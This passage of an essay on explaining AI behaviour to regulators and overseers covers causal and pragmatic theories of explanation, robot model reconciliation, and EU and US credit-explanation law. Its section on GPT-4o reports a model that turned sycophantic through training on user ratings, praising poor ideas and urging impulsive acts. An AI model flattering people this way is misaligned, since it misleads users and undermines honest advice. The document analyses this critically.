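Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the listener's beliefs but require a cause. They describe the world with equations that state what depends on what, for instance that Victoria is tanned if she was on the islands and it was sunny, or if she used a salon. In the basic version, the explainee knows the equations but not all the facts. X explains E to that person if it meets four conditions:

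1. E is true in every situation the person considers possible.
2. In each of those situations where X is true, X is a cause of E.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it would also be a cause in all the situations where that part is true.
4. The person considers it possible that X is true and possible that it is false.

Roughly, X is a cause of E if E would not have happened without X, where we may imagine some other factors being different. If Victoria both sunbathed and used a salon, each counts as a cause, because each would have made the difference without the other.

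On this definition, "I was in the Canary Islands" does not fully explain the tan. The friend has to allow for the possibility that she went, it rained, and she used a salon, in which case the trip did not cause the tan. The full explanation is that she went and it was sunny. Halpern and Pearl call the trip a *partial explanation* and score it by the probability that it was a cause, given that she went and is tanned. In their illustration, the score is 0.9. With the friend's numbers above, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.902, or about 0.998, because he thinks a salon is very unlikely. If he knows that it rained, the score is zero. The barometer also scores zero, since forcing its needle up would not stop the rain. The third condition rules out the coin.

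The causal condition rules out fewer bad explanations when the listener is wrong about how things work. In their general version, Halpern and Pearl allow for listeners who are unsure of the equations, and X then has to be a cause in the situations the listener considers possible. If the visitor is merely unsure whether men can become pregnant, the pills fail this condition, because they prevent nothing in some of the situations she considers possible. If she is certain that men become pregnant just as women do, the pills can meet all four conditions. Halpern and Pearl mention that one could also require X to be true, but this would not exclude the pills, because John really does take them. One would also have to require that the real situation be among those she considers possible, which means that she has no false beliefs about the matter.

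Many people who ask about AI have such beliefs. Suppose a commissioner thinks that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. When the chatbot gives a wrong answer, she may accept the explanation that the company let some of its records go out of date. The records could be out of date without having affected the answer.

### When the listener should refuse

For Gärdenfors, the listener only has to take in information. Shahvisi (2021), in *Resisting Wrongful Explanations*, gives the listener a more active part. Drawing on van Fraassen and Achinstein, Shahvisi holds that an explanation succeeds when the listener revises her background assumptions as the explainer intends, so that the event looks ordinary. Because the listener is the main judge of whether the explanation has succeeded, she can refuse it, and sometimes should.

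Shahvisi's main case comes from New York in the 1980s, where many shop owners installed buzzers and kept out people who looked "undesirable", which they judged mostly by race. Patricia Williams, a Black legal scholar, described a letter to the *New York Times* whose white writers asked Black readers to admit that they would keep themselves out too. Shops normally admit customers, so a woman refused entry has reason to be surprised. The explanation offered would remove her surprise only if she came to see herself as a threat, which would mean giving up a true belief. Shahvisi recommends that she, or better a bystander with less to lose, pretend not to understand. The bystander can ask what made the shopkeeper think the woman was dangerous, and keep asking until he has to state his assumption aloud.

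One can object that this treats two questions as one. If the question is why the shopkeeper kept her out, the answer is that he believed a stereotype, and anyone can learn this without sharing the belief. The stereotype has to be true only if the question is why he was *right* to keep her out. Shahvisi grants that the person who refuses to understand does understand in a limited sense, so they are really refusing the justification. But people often offer a justification as if it were only an explanation, and phrases such as "you have to understand that" make it awkward to accept the explanation without the justification.

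Shahvisi warns that an explanation can be correct as far as it goes and still mislead because it stops too early. Suppose a regulator asks a bank why applicants from one district get worse scores, and the bank replies that people there are worse risks. This may correctly describe the repayment records, but if she asks nothing more, she may conclude that something about the residents makes them unreliable. If she asks why the records look like that, she might learn that the bank used to charge the district higher interest, which made its loans harder to repay.

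Refusal can also be abused. Shahvisi acknowledges that powerful people sometimes pretend not to understand a speaker in order to discredit them, and an overseer who can ban a product could do this to its developer.

If an explanation succeeds whenever it removes the listener's surprise, a lie can be a successful explanation. Shahvisi gives the example of a child who asks why the mince pie has gone and hears that Santa ate it. Gärdenfors's definition does not exclude this answer either. It compares the probability of an empty plate with and without a visit from Santa, and that comparison is the same whether or not Santa exists.

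An explainer can also remove surprise by lowering the listener's expectations of the system. Suppose a bank's system refuses a man with a high income and no debts, and the regulator had thought the chance of this was one in a thousand. The bank tells her that systems of this kind refuse one sound applicant in twenty. If she believes this, she will consider the refusal fifty times more probable than before, which would make the bank's reply a powerful explanation by Chajewska and Halpern's measure. The error rate helps her decide whether to allow the system at all, but she still doesn't know why it refused this man.

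### Correcting a person's picture of a robot

Some engineers have turned correcting a listener's expectations into a calculation. A planning program contains a model of its task, which lists the starting state, the goal, and what each action requires and brings about. It searches for the series of actions that reaches the goal with the least effort. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) objected that earlier programs justified their plans by their own models, and called this a "soliloquy". A person watching a robot judges its plan by their own, different model of the task. If that model allows a plan that takes less effort, the robot seems to be wasting effort.

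In *model reconciliation*, the robot explains its plan by correcting the person's model. It looks for the smallest set of changes, all true according to its own model, that would make its plan look at least as good to the person as any other.

The example uses the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. It has to carry a block across a room, and its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck in the arm, move, put down the block. A person who expects three steps sees no point in the tuck. In fact the robot may topple if it drives with its arm out and its body raised. The person's model differs from the robot's in three ways:

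- The person does not know that the robot must tuck its arm before it moves.
- The person does not know that it must lower its body before it moves.
- The person does not know that tucking the arm also lowers the body.

The program could list all three, but one is enough. If it tells the person that the arm must be tucked, the shortest plan in the person's model also has four steps, so the robot's plan looks as good as any. Neither of the others would work alone. If the person hears only that the body must be low, the robot's plan seems bound to fail, because as far as the person knows, the robot never lowers its body.

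The smallest explanation can fail once the person learns more. Suppose the person hears about the arm, is satisfied, and later reads in a manual that the body must be low. The robot's plan looks wrong again, because the person still doesn't know that tucking lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that no further true correction can undo. For the Fetch, adding that tucking lowers the body is enough.

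The same group tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018). They asked 22 people to explain a rescue robot's route to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of those who could say as much as they liked corrected every difference between the maps, while most of those asked to say as little as possible gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections. In a second experiment, 27 people played the commander and earned points for judging whether the robot's route was the best available. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged correctly. The task suited the method well because the maps differed only in where rubble blocked the way, and participants could see each correction on the map.

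All this assumes that the program has the person's model, written in the same form as its own. Chakraborti and colleagues admit that a real robot would have to learn that model. They also assume that the person can work out the best plan as well as the program can.

Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, drop the assumption that the robot knows the person's model, and have the robot find the person's mistakes through conversation. In their example, block A sits on block B, and the goal is to have B on A. The person proposes stacking B on A. The robot objects that it must be holding B first. The person proposes picking B up and then stacking it, and the robot objects that it can't pick up B while something is on top of it. The person then accepts the robot's four-step plan. The person is still wrong about what unstacking requires, but the robot has no way to discover this mistake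 because it did not affect the plan. The method also relies on both sides being truthful and using the same vocabulary.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use a language model to infer the mismatch from a user's ordinary question. Their robot is an arm mounted on a wheelchair. If the user asks why it can't grasp the greenish cup, the language model checks whether the robot has such cups in its records, has detected this one, and can carry out the action. The user can also correct the robot, for example by saying that a drawer it has recorded as open is shut. The 2017 method would instead have persuaded the user that the drawer was open. In tests on recorded scenes, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79 per cent of the failures caused by an unmet requirement.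 Some errors arose because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, and adding a short dictionary of odd terms raised the second figure to 92 per cent. The team has not yet run a study with users.

Each of these robots has an explicit list of assumptions, which a program can compare with a person's. The bank's network has no such list, so its engineers would have to find out what the network in effect assumes about borrowers before they could tell the woman which of her assumptions differ.

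### What people want when a system surprises them

Gärdenfors's theory suggests that people need an explanation mainly when something surprises them, and van Fraassen's contrast class suggests that they then want to know why they didn't get what they expected. Riveiro and Thill (2021), in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'*, tested this with 181 participants. Participants saw how a program had sorted pieces of text into categories, each time with an explanation of either why it chose that category (factual) or why it chose that category instead of another (counterfactual). The researchers predicted that factual explanations would suit outputs people expected and counterfactual ones would suit surprises.

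Only the first half of the prediction held. When the output was surprising, neither kind of explanation seemed adequate, although counterfactual explanations appeared to contain some of what people needed.

Riveiro and Thill (2022) report a second study in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, in which they asked people what explanation, if any, they would like. One group picked from a list and the other answered in their own words. When the output matched their expectations, most participants wanted no explanation, and the others mostly wanted to know which features of the text had led to it. When it did not match, the group using the list disagreed among themselves, while the other group slightly favoured an explanation of how the program's inner workings had produced the output.

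These results support Gärdenfors's account of when people ask for explanations, but they count against the idea that naming the expected alternative is enough to satisfy them. Someone who sees a program file a football report under "religion" may wonder whether the program works at all, and comparing the two categories doesn't answer that question. But the studies recorded what people preferred or found suitable, and people can prefer an explanation that teaches them little.

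### Why ChatGPT began to flatter people

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model ChatGPT used at the time. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic. It praised poor ideas and, according to OpenAI, also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

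In its first post, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In the second, it explained that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

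OpenAI's expectations were wrong, as were its users'. The company had thought the update too subtle to announce in advance. Its tests of the model's behaviour had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to revise its assumption that a model has improved if the tests look good and users like its answers. Readers of the posts can revise the same assumption. Anyone who knows that people enjoy agreement, and learns that the company trained the model partly on what people enjoy, will find the flattery unsurprising.

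The ease of that step is a reason for caution, because the story would be just as believable if the fresher data had caused most of the problem. A lay reader could not inspect the ratings, the strength of each reward or the test results, and the posts described no experiment in which OpenAI removed the new reward and kept the other changes. OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that the changes "may have" played a part. In Halpern and Pearl's terms, the reader has a partial explanation and cannot tell how good it is. When the company later explained ChatGPT's references to goblins, it at least reported how often the reward had favoured the creature words, although outsiders could not check those figures either.

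### When nothing seems surprising

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because trial users liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. The testers could compare the model's behaviour with how they thought it should behave, but a user who simply enjoyed the praise had no reason to ask for an explanation.

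Many overseers are in that user's position. Suppose they read that a chatbot agrees with 95 per cent of the false statements people put to it. An engineer who remembers 20 per cent for the previous version will be alarmed. A legislator who had no idea what figure to expect will find 95 per cent no more surprising than 5. She may even find it reassuring if she assumes that computers should do as they are told. In Riveiro and Thill's second study, most people wanted no explanation of an output that matched their expectations. Skipping the explanation saves time when the expectations are sound, but when they are wrong, people may never ask the question that matters.

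The same legislator may be startled by something harmless. If she asks the same question twice and gets different answers, she may suspect a fault or a deception, even though chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random. The engineers could spend the whole hearing explaining this and never get to the 95 per cent.

Someone therefore has to give her an expectation before she can be usefully surprised. The engineers could tell her how the previous version behaved, how competing systems behave, or what they predicted before the test. But whoever supplies the expectation can set it low. If the bank tells a commissioner that its system refuses one sound applicant in twenty, she is unlikely to ask about the next such refusal.

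## What should the listener be able to do afterwards?

An explanation can remove a legislator's surprise and still leave her unable to do her job. Suppose she is convinced by an account of why ChatGPT began to flatter people, and then has to vote on a bill that would make companies test chatbots for flattery before release. The explanation has failed if she can't use it to work out whether such a test would have caught the problem.

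On this view, an explanation is adequate when it lets the listener draw the inferences needed for a given purpose. Nyrup and Robinson base their definition of explainability on this view, which also has a mathematical version.

### Understanding as an ability

Nyrup and Robinson conclude that understanding is an ability to draw inferences, and that the purpose determines which inferences matter. Someone might memorise a computer textbook and know that the hard disk stores programs and that overheating breaks components. If their own computer stops working and it doesn't occur to them that the disk may have failed, we would hesitate to say that they understand computers. The purpose matters too. For example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because she could repair it.

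Their definition has four variables:

- P is the thing to explain, such as a model, a whole system or a single prediction.
- S is the explainer, who may be a person, a person with a software tool, or a program that generates explanations by itself.
- A is the audience.
- C is the conversation in which people discuss whether P is explainable. It determines which purposes count.

A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that the explainer can give them information that lets them draw the inferences about it needed for the purposes at hand. So nobody can say how explainable a system is without naming an audience and a purpose.

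The people discussing the system set the purposes of an explanation, and they need not be its audience. A parliament may decide that loan applicants should be able to contest a refusal, and judge banks' explanations by that standard, even if most applicants only want to know when to reapply. A commissioner may want only reassurance, but the public can still ask whether the explanation she received would let her spot a dangerous system. Nyrup and Robinson do not say which purposes ought to count, but they want people to argue about that openly instead of disguising it as a dispute about what "explainable" means.

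### Predicting who will wake from a coma

Their main case is a model that predicts whether patients at a military hospital in Beijing who are unconscious after brain injuries will recover within twelve months. It uses brain scans and a few clinical details, and it was right about 88 per cent of the patients in a validation set that included people from another hospital. Eight patients in that set regained consciousness although doctors had given them scores low enough that their families could legally have withdrawn life support. The model had predicted seven of these recoveries.

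The researchers who built the model called it interpretable. It only weights nine inputs and adds them up, the inputs are quantities that neuroscientists already use, and earlier studies had linked some of the brain areas to consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson consider whether this makes the model interpretable enough for three purposes.

A neuroscientist who wants to compare the model with earlier findings can do so easily, so for her it is highly explainable.

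A physician has to decide whether to start using the model now in a hospital whose patients differ from those in Beijing. She needs to infer whether the same correlations hold for her patients. The model relies partly on activity in a network of brain areas, and that activity varies with childhood poverty, depression, antidepressants and inflammation, among other things. Nobody knows whether these factors also affect it in coma patients, so she can list the risks but can't tell how serious they are.

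Suppose a doctor must combine a discouraging prediction from the model with an encouraging blood test. The test adds little if the substance in the blood comes from the same brain activity that the model measures, and much more if it comes from a separate process. The doctor may also need practice with the model, which no explanation can supply. One hospital trained two nurses to monitor its sepsis-detection program and turn the program's outputs into actions for the other staff.

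The physician's decision resembles a regulator's decision to license a system. The model's formula is short enough to fit on an index card and the explainer is hiding nothing, but the knowledge she needs does not exist yet, so the best remedy may be to test the model on local patients.

Even a simple rule can be hard to connect with what people know. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a program that predicts traffic jams at a junction from activity in certain pixels of the city's camera images. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to anyone. If they show the turn-off to a road that leads to the junction, a traffic planner can see why the rule works and infer that roadworks might stop it from working. If they show a car park across the city, the planner knows what the program is responding to but not why activity there predicts a jam.

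### A speaker, a listener and a decision

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* makes usefulness precise by describing a conversation between a speaker and a listener who has a decision to make. The model has three stages:

1. A *literal listener* has a set of causal situations that he considers possible, each with a probability. When he hears "because X", he discards every situation in which X was not a cause of the event, and keeps the relative odds of the rest.
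2. A *speaker* knows the actual situation and the listener's decision. She predicts how the literal listener would act on each thing she could say, and picks the statement that would lead to the best result for him, after subtracting the effort of producing and understanding it.
3. A *pragmatic listener* knows that she chooses in this way. He considers in which situations she would have said what she did, and revises his beliefs accordingly.

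Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, in *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, a shorter version of the same work, measure an explanation by how much better the listener does with it than without it:

Goodness(m, M, u) = Σₐ π_L(a | m) · R(a, M, u) − Σₐ π_Prior(a) · R(a, M, u)

- m is the explanation.
- M states what depends on what, and u gives the background facts. Together they describe the actual situation.
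- a is an action open to the listener, and Σₐ means adding up over all such actions.
- R(a, M, u) is the reward, or how well action a turns out in the actual situation.
- π_L(a | m) is the probability that the pragmatic listener takes action a after hearing m.
- π_Prior(a) is the probability that he would have taken it without any explanation.

If the result is positive, the explanation helped. If it is negative, the speaker should have kept quiet.

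### Whether to replace a thatched roof

A house burns down near Bob's. He knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but he doesn't know whether either of these causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only the roof mattered, only the drought mattered, the fire needed both, or either would have been enough. Bob's own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. The pay-offs are as follows:

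| Bob's choice | Only the roof mattered | Only the drought mattered | The fire needed both | Either was enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the roof | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

In fact, the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Alice knows this and can tell Bob either "because the roof was thatched" or "because of the drought". Both explanations are true, and each rules out one of his four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But his decision depends only on whether thatch causes fires.

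Harding and colleagues allow for listeners who choose imperfectly. The better an option looks to Bob, the more often he takes it, with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward), where a higher β means a more reliable chooser. If β is 1 and Alice always makes the most useful statement, the results are:

| What Bob hears | What he thinks may have happened | Expected reward for keeping the roof | Chance that he replaces it | Goodness |
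|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Any of the four | −0.5 | 62% | – |
| "Because the roof was thatched" | Anything except the drought alone | −1 | 73% | +0.11 |
| "Because of the drought" | The drought alone | +1 | 27% | −0.35 |

Bob's actual payoff from keeping the roof is −1, so his average payoff is minus the chance that he keeps it. This is −0.38 if he hears nothing and −0.27 if he hears about the roof, a gain of 0.11. The drought answer is true but leaves Bob worse off than hearing nothing, because he assumes that Alice would have mentioned the roof if it had mattered.

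Oddly, this measure can give an explanation a score of zero even when Bob learns from it. A perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof without any explanation, since he expects to lose by keeping it. Alice's better answer teaches him that thatch causes fires but doesn't change his decision, so it scores zero. The model can partly fix this by including several decisions Bob might face, weighted by how likely each is, because knowledge that doesn't affect one decision may affect another.

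*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* distinguishes Alice's explanation from advice by supposing that she doesn't know what Bob wants. He may want to protect his house, or he may want it to burn so that he can claim the insurance. The advice "replace your roof" would suit only the first aim, but the fact that thatch helped cause the fire is useful for both.

The model also drops the rule, shared by Gärdenfors and by Halpern and Pearl, that an explanation must tell the listener something new. Suppose Bob forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and today he arrives late to meet Charlie and finds him cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason and wonders whether the birthday is another. If Alice says "because you were late", she cites a cause Bob already knew about. But he can infer that the birthday isn't a reason, since she would have mentioned it, and he can apologise just for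 being late.

### When the purpose is unknown

Explainers often don't know what the listener will do with the answer. An engineer who testifies before a committee can't foresee every bill its members will write. For such cases, Harding and colleagues use a *manipulation game*. The listener picks one factor to change, and scores in each possible circumstance where changing it would have changed whether the event happened. Each circumstance is weighted by its probability. A good explanation helps the listener pick a high-scoring factor.

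Suppose one house in ten has a thatched roof and there is a drought 60 per cent of the time. If a fire needs both, changing the roof makes a difference only when there is a drought, so the roof scores 0.6. Changing the weather makes a difference only to thatched houses, so the drought scores 0.1. Alice should cite the roof, the rarer factor. If either is enough, the roof matters only when there is no drought, so it scores 0.4. The drought matters to every house without thatch and scores 0.9, so Alice should cite the drought. In experiments, people also tend to cite the unusual cause when an event needed both, and the usual one when either was enough.

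The game is a reasonable substitute when the aim is to control future events, but it suits a judge less well. Its score depends on what would happen across many possible circumstances. It doesn't depend on which of them actually held, which a judge needs to know to decide who caused a particular fire.

People seem to adapt explanations to what the listener can do. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) varied the listener's goals and available actions across twelve conditions. Participants preferred explanations that were true and pointed to the best action.

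Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, measured whether explanations help listeners act better. They showed 50 people complete maps of a dungeon and asked them to write messages that would help a partner, who could see only the nearby squares, to find a treasure. A program scored each message by simulating a partner who followed it, rewarding messages that reliably led to the treasure by a short path and penalising those that the partner had to keep reinterpreting. When 150 other people searched for the treasure with one of these messages, their paths were about eight steps shorter on average than those of people with no message. Each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or from medium to good, saved nearly four steps. The study shows that researchers can test an explanation by what people do with it, although these messages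 explained *how* to do something rather than *why* something happened, and everyone knew the goal.

### An explainer with something to lose

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* assumes that the speaker knows the actual situation and wants only to help the listener, though it allows that later work could drop both assumptions. A developer answering its regulator may not fit either assumption. It may be unsure of the cause, as OpenAI was with GPT-4o's flattery, and if it expects a fine, it has a reason to word its answer to protect itself.

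The roof example shows how badly a true explanation can mislead. Suppose Alice, who sells thatch, truthfully tells Bob that the house burned down because of the drought. If he assumes she is being cooperative, he concludes that roofs don't matter, and there is only a 27 per cent chance that he replaces his. If he takes her words literally, he rules out only the possibility that the roof alone was to blame, and the chance is 58 per cent. He is misled because he reads between the lines, a habit that helps him with friends. A regulator should therefore be slow to conclude that a factor played no part because the developer didn't mention it, and should ask about it directly.

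In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own system, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal that the applicant may challenge. They applied four explanation programs to one prediction by a system that used twelve facts about a person. One program gave great weight to the first fact, while another gave the most weight to the ninth. Each program defines a fact's contribution differently, and no definition is uniquely correct. A bank can therefore choose whichever program gives the most convenient answer, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had done anything wrong.

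Bordt and colleagues also point out that people have more reason to tell the truth when they will need the listener's trust again. A bank may never see a rejected applicant again, but a large developer will deal with the same regulator for years. This gives the developer some incentive to be accurate, if the regulator has a good chance of discovering inaccuracies.

### Useful but false

If explanations exist to serve purposes, a false explanation that serves its purpose might count as a good one. Nyrup and Robinson discuss an example based on Kitcher and Salmon's astrologer. A system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma, and the relatives ask why. If the relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose that matters is to give them a coherent story about the illness, an account of the stars would be a good explanation by Nyrup and Robinson's definition.

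Nyrup and Robinson accept this but think it does little harm. People rarely want only a coherent story, and where truth is also a goal, the astrological account fails. Anyone who thinks relatives should have the truth can criticise the choice of purpose, for instance as paternalistic. Nyrup and Robinson also want to allow that a dying patient may sometimes need a meaningful story more than an accurate one.

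False explanations don't always lead overseers to bad decisions, so an improvement in people's decisions is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025, *Explanations are a Means to an End*) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from an AI system. Highlighting the words that had influenced the system raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points, although the random highlights contained no information about how the system worked.

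The formal model has a similar gap. Its formula for choosing what to say counts only usefulness and effort, so a false statement that led the listener to the right action could score as well as a true one. Sumers, Ho and colleagues address this in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* by modelling a speaker who cares about the accuracy of the listener's beliefs as well as the success of their actions.

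Overseers have a practical reason to insist on true explanations, because they use them more than once. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice because of a reward used in its training, but the developer tells the regulator that the training data was out of date. The developer retrains the chatbot on newer data and drops the reward at the same time, so the dangerous advice stops even though the explanation was false. The regulator then requires every company to keep its training data up to date, but the next company to use the same reward has the same problem.

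### What different overseers need to work out

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* separates decisions that look forward, such as whether to replace a roof, from those that look back, such as whom to hold responsible. Overseers make both kinds. The bank's system, which gives worse scores to applicants from one district, shows how their needs differ:

| Decision | What the overseer needs to infer | For the bank's system |
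|---|---|---|
| License a system | How it will behave with new people and in new conditions, and where it is likely to fail | Will it score people sensibly in a region that its records don't cover? |
| Order a fix | Which change would stop the behaviour, and what else that change would affect | If the bank removes home addresses, will the scores recover, or do other details reveal where people live? |
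| Assign blame | What caused this particular harm, and who could have foreseen or prevented it | Did the penalty cost this woman her loan, and had the bank seen figures that revealed it? |
| Write a rule | Which causes will recur in other companies' systems, including future ones | Do other banks' records also reflect years of higher interest in poor districts? |

An explanation that serves one of these decisions may be useless for another. The warning from OpenAI's expert testers about the sycophantic GPT-4o does not help explain why the model flattered people, so an engineer repairing the model could ignore it, but it might be the most important fact for a judge deciding whether the company had been careless. Hanson's doctor, barrister, carriage-builder and town planner may all be describing parts of one causal story, but what each should say depends on who is listening. If the doctor had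 witnessed the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, she should talk about the driver rather than about haemorrhages.

### Five conditions for an adequate explanation

The accounts so far suggest five conditions that an explanation of AI behaviour should meet:

1. *It answers the question asked.* If a woman asks why the bank refused her rather than her brother, it must cite something that differs between them.
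2. *It is true of the system.* Whatever it cites must really have helped to produce the behaviour. Other true explanations may exist, and it may leave things out, but it must not depend on the omission to mislead.
3. *It connects with what the explainee knows.* It uses ideas she already has or can acquire in the time available, and corrects any false belief that would make her misread it.
4. *It supports the inferences needed.* Afterwards, she can work out what her decision requires, such as whether a proposed fix would succeed.
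5. *The explainee has some way to check it.* She can find evidence for or against it that does not consist only of the explainer's word.

The fourth condition is a matter of degree, and Guo and colleagues show how to measure it. They compare how much an ideal reasoner could gain from the available information with how much people gain from an explanation. In one test, the task was to tell whether a model had learned from toxic comments, using a list of its most important internal features. An ideal reasoner needed only three features to do nearly as well as possible. A language model standing in for a human auditor improved by 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five. The explanation contained most of the useful information, but the auditor did not manage to use it.

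The condition most open to dispute is that the explainee can check the explanation. Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without letting them verify the AI system's recommendation. It might help them notice something in the case that they had overlooked, or warn them that the system is unreliable. They are right that an explanation can help someone who can't check it. But in their framework a fixed procedure produces the explanation, so nobody is choosing it to win an argument. When the explainer has something to lose, an overseer who can't check the explanation can't tell whether it is true, and she may make a confident decision based on a false explanation that suits the explainer.

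An overseer can check an explanation without understanding the whole system, and she may have experts do it for her. If the bank says it refused the woman because of her debts, the regulator can have someone rerun the application with the debts a third lower and everything else unchanged. If the score hardly changes, even with the debts removed altogether, the regulator has good reason to doubt the bank's explanation.

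## What explanations do laws and regulators ask for?

A bank that refuses a loan may have to explain its system to the applicant, to its own staff and to a financial regulator. European law sets a separate standard for each, usually for a stated purpose. The applicant must be able to contest the refusal, the staff to overrule the system, and the regulator to judge whether the system complies with the rules. This fits Nyrup and Robinson's view that judging an explanation requires naming its audience and purpose.

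### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement, if the effects are significant. Under Article 15, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Article 12 requires the company to answer concisely and in plain language. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score counts as such a decision if another company relies heavily on the score.

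In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the rating, the agency sent her a score and said that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. But the score suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the rating.

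An Austrian federal court found in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, declined to act because it thought the agency had already told her enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
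- the ranges within which different data received the same value, as when a formula treats everyone in their thirties alike.

The expert added a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check all this.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the woman it refused, for instance, that it would have lent to her if her debts had been a third lower. This would answer the kind of what-if question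 that Woodward thinks an explanation must answer.

The Court also compared translations of the word "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR use words that mean "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the German and English words can suggest both that information is intelligible and that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It also said the main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. An explanation therefore falls short if CK can't tell from it what to dispute, even if it is true.

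The Court's example covers only changes in the person's own data. The woman could not learn from such an explanation why the bank refused her request this spring after approving the same one last autumn, because the bank had changed its limit while her data stayed the same. "Procedure and principles" may be broad enough to include the new limit, but the Court did not decide whether it does.

It is also unclear how CK could check what the agency tells her. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be worthless if companies could give false information, and it saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet had done so. The Court of Justice replied that the agency must explain why the score it sent her differed from the rating it used, but did not say that she must be able to verify the explanation herself. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to an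 authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

Few people could have understood the expert's list, though it would have helped CK check the agency's account. A sentence about her debts is easy to understand, but she could hardly check it unless someone reran the calculation with different figures.

### Other rules on refusing credit

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, for people seriously affected by a decision based on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. Systems that judge creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one applies even when a loan officer reads the score and then decides for herself. The current wording, quoted in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The bank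 must give this explanation even if another company built the system.

A system's role is easier to explain than its logic. The bank could say that the system rates risk, that officers refuse anyone rated above a certain limit, and that this applicant's rating was above it. That explanation would be clear and true, but she would still not know what to change or dispute. Article 86 does not specify whether the "main elements" include the debts that contributed to her rating.

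American lenders follow an older rule, Regulation B, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them, and it may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the lender must give its actual reason, such as the age of her car, even if she cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not say how a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. She may therefore get the true reason without understanding it, whereas the Court of Justice also requires the explanation to be intelligible.

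### Explaining a system to staff and authorities

The AI Act also requires developers to explain high-risk systems to the organisations that use them and to the authorities that inspect them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A bank's system that is in service before the relevant date is exempt unless someone later makes significant changes to its design. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

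Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because legislators did not postpone it. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful whether someone refused a loan can use Article 86 yet.

Article 13 deals with the instructions that a developer gives to the organisation using its system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, under which the instructions must, where applicable, enable that organisation to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 concerns the employees who supervise the system. The developer must supply it in a form that enables them to:

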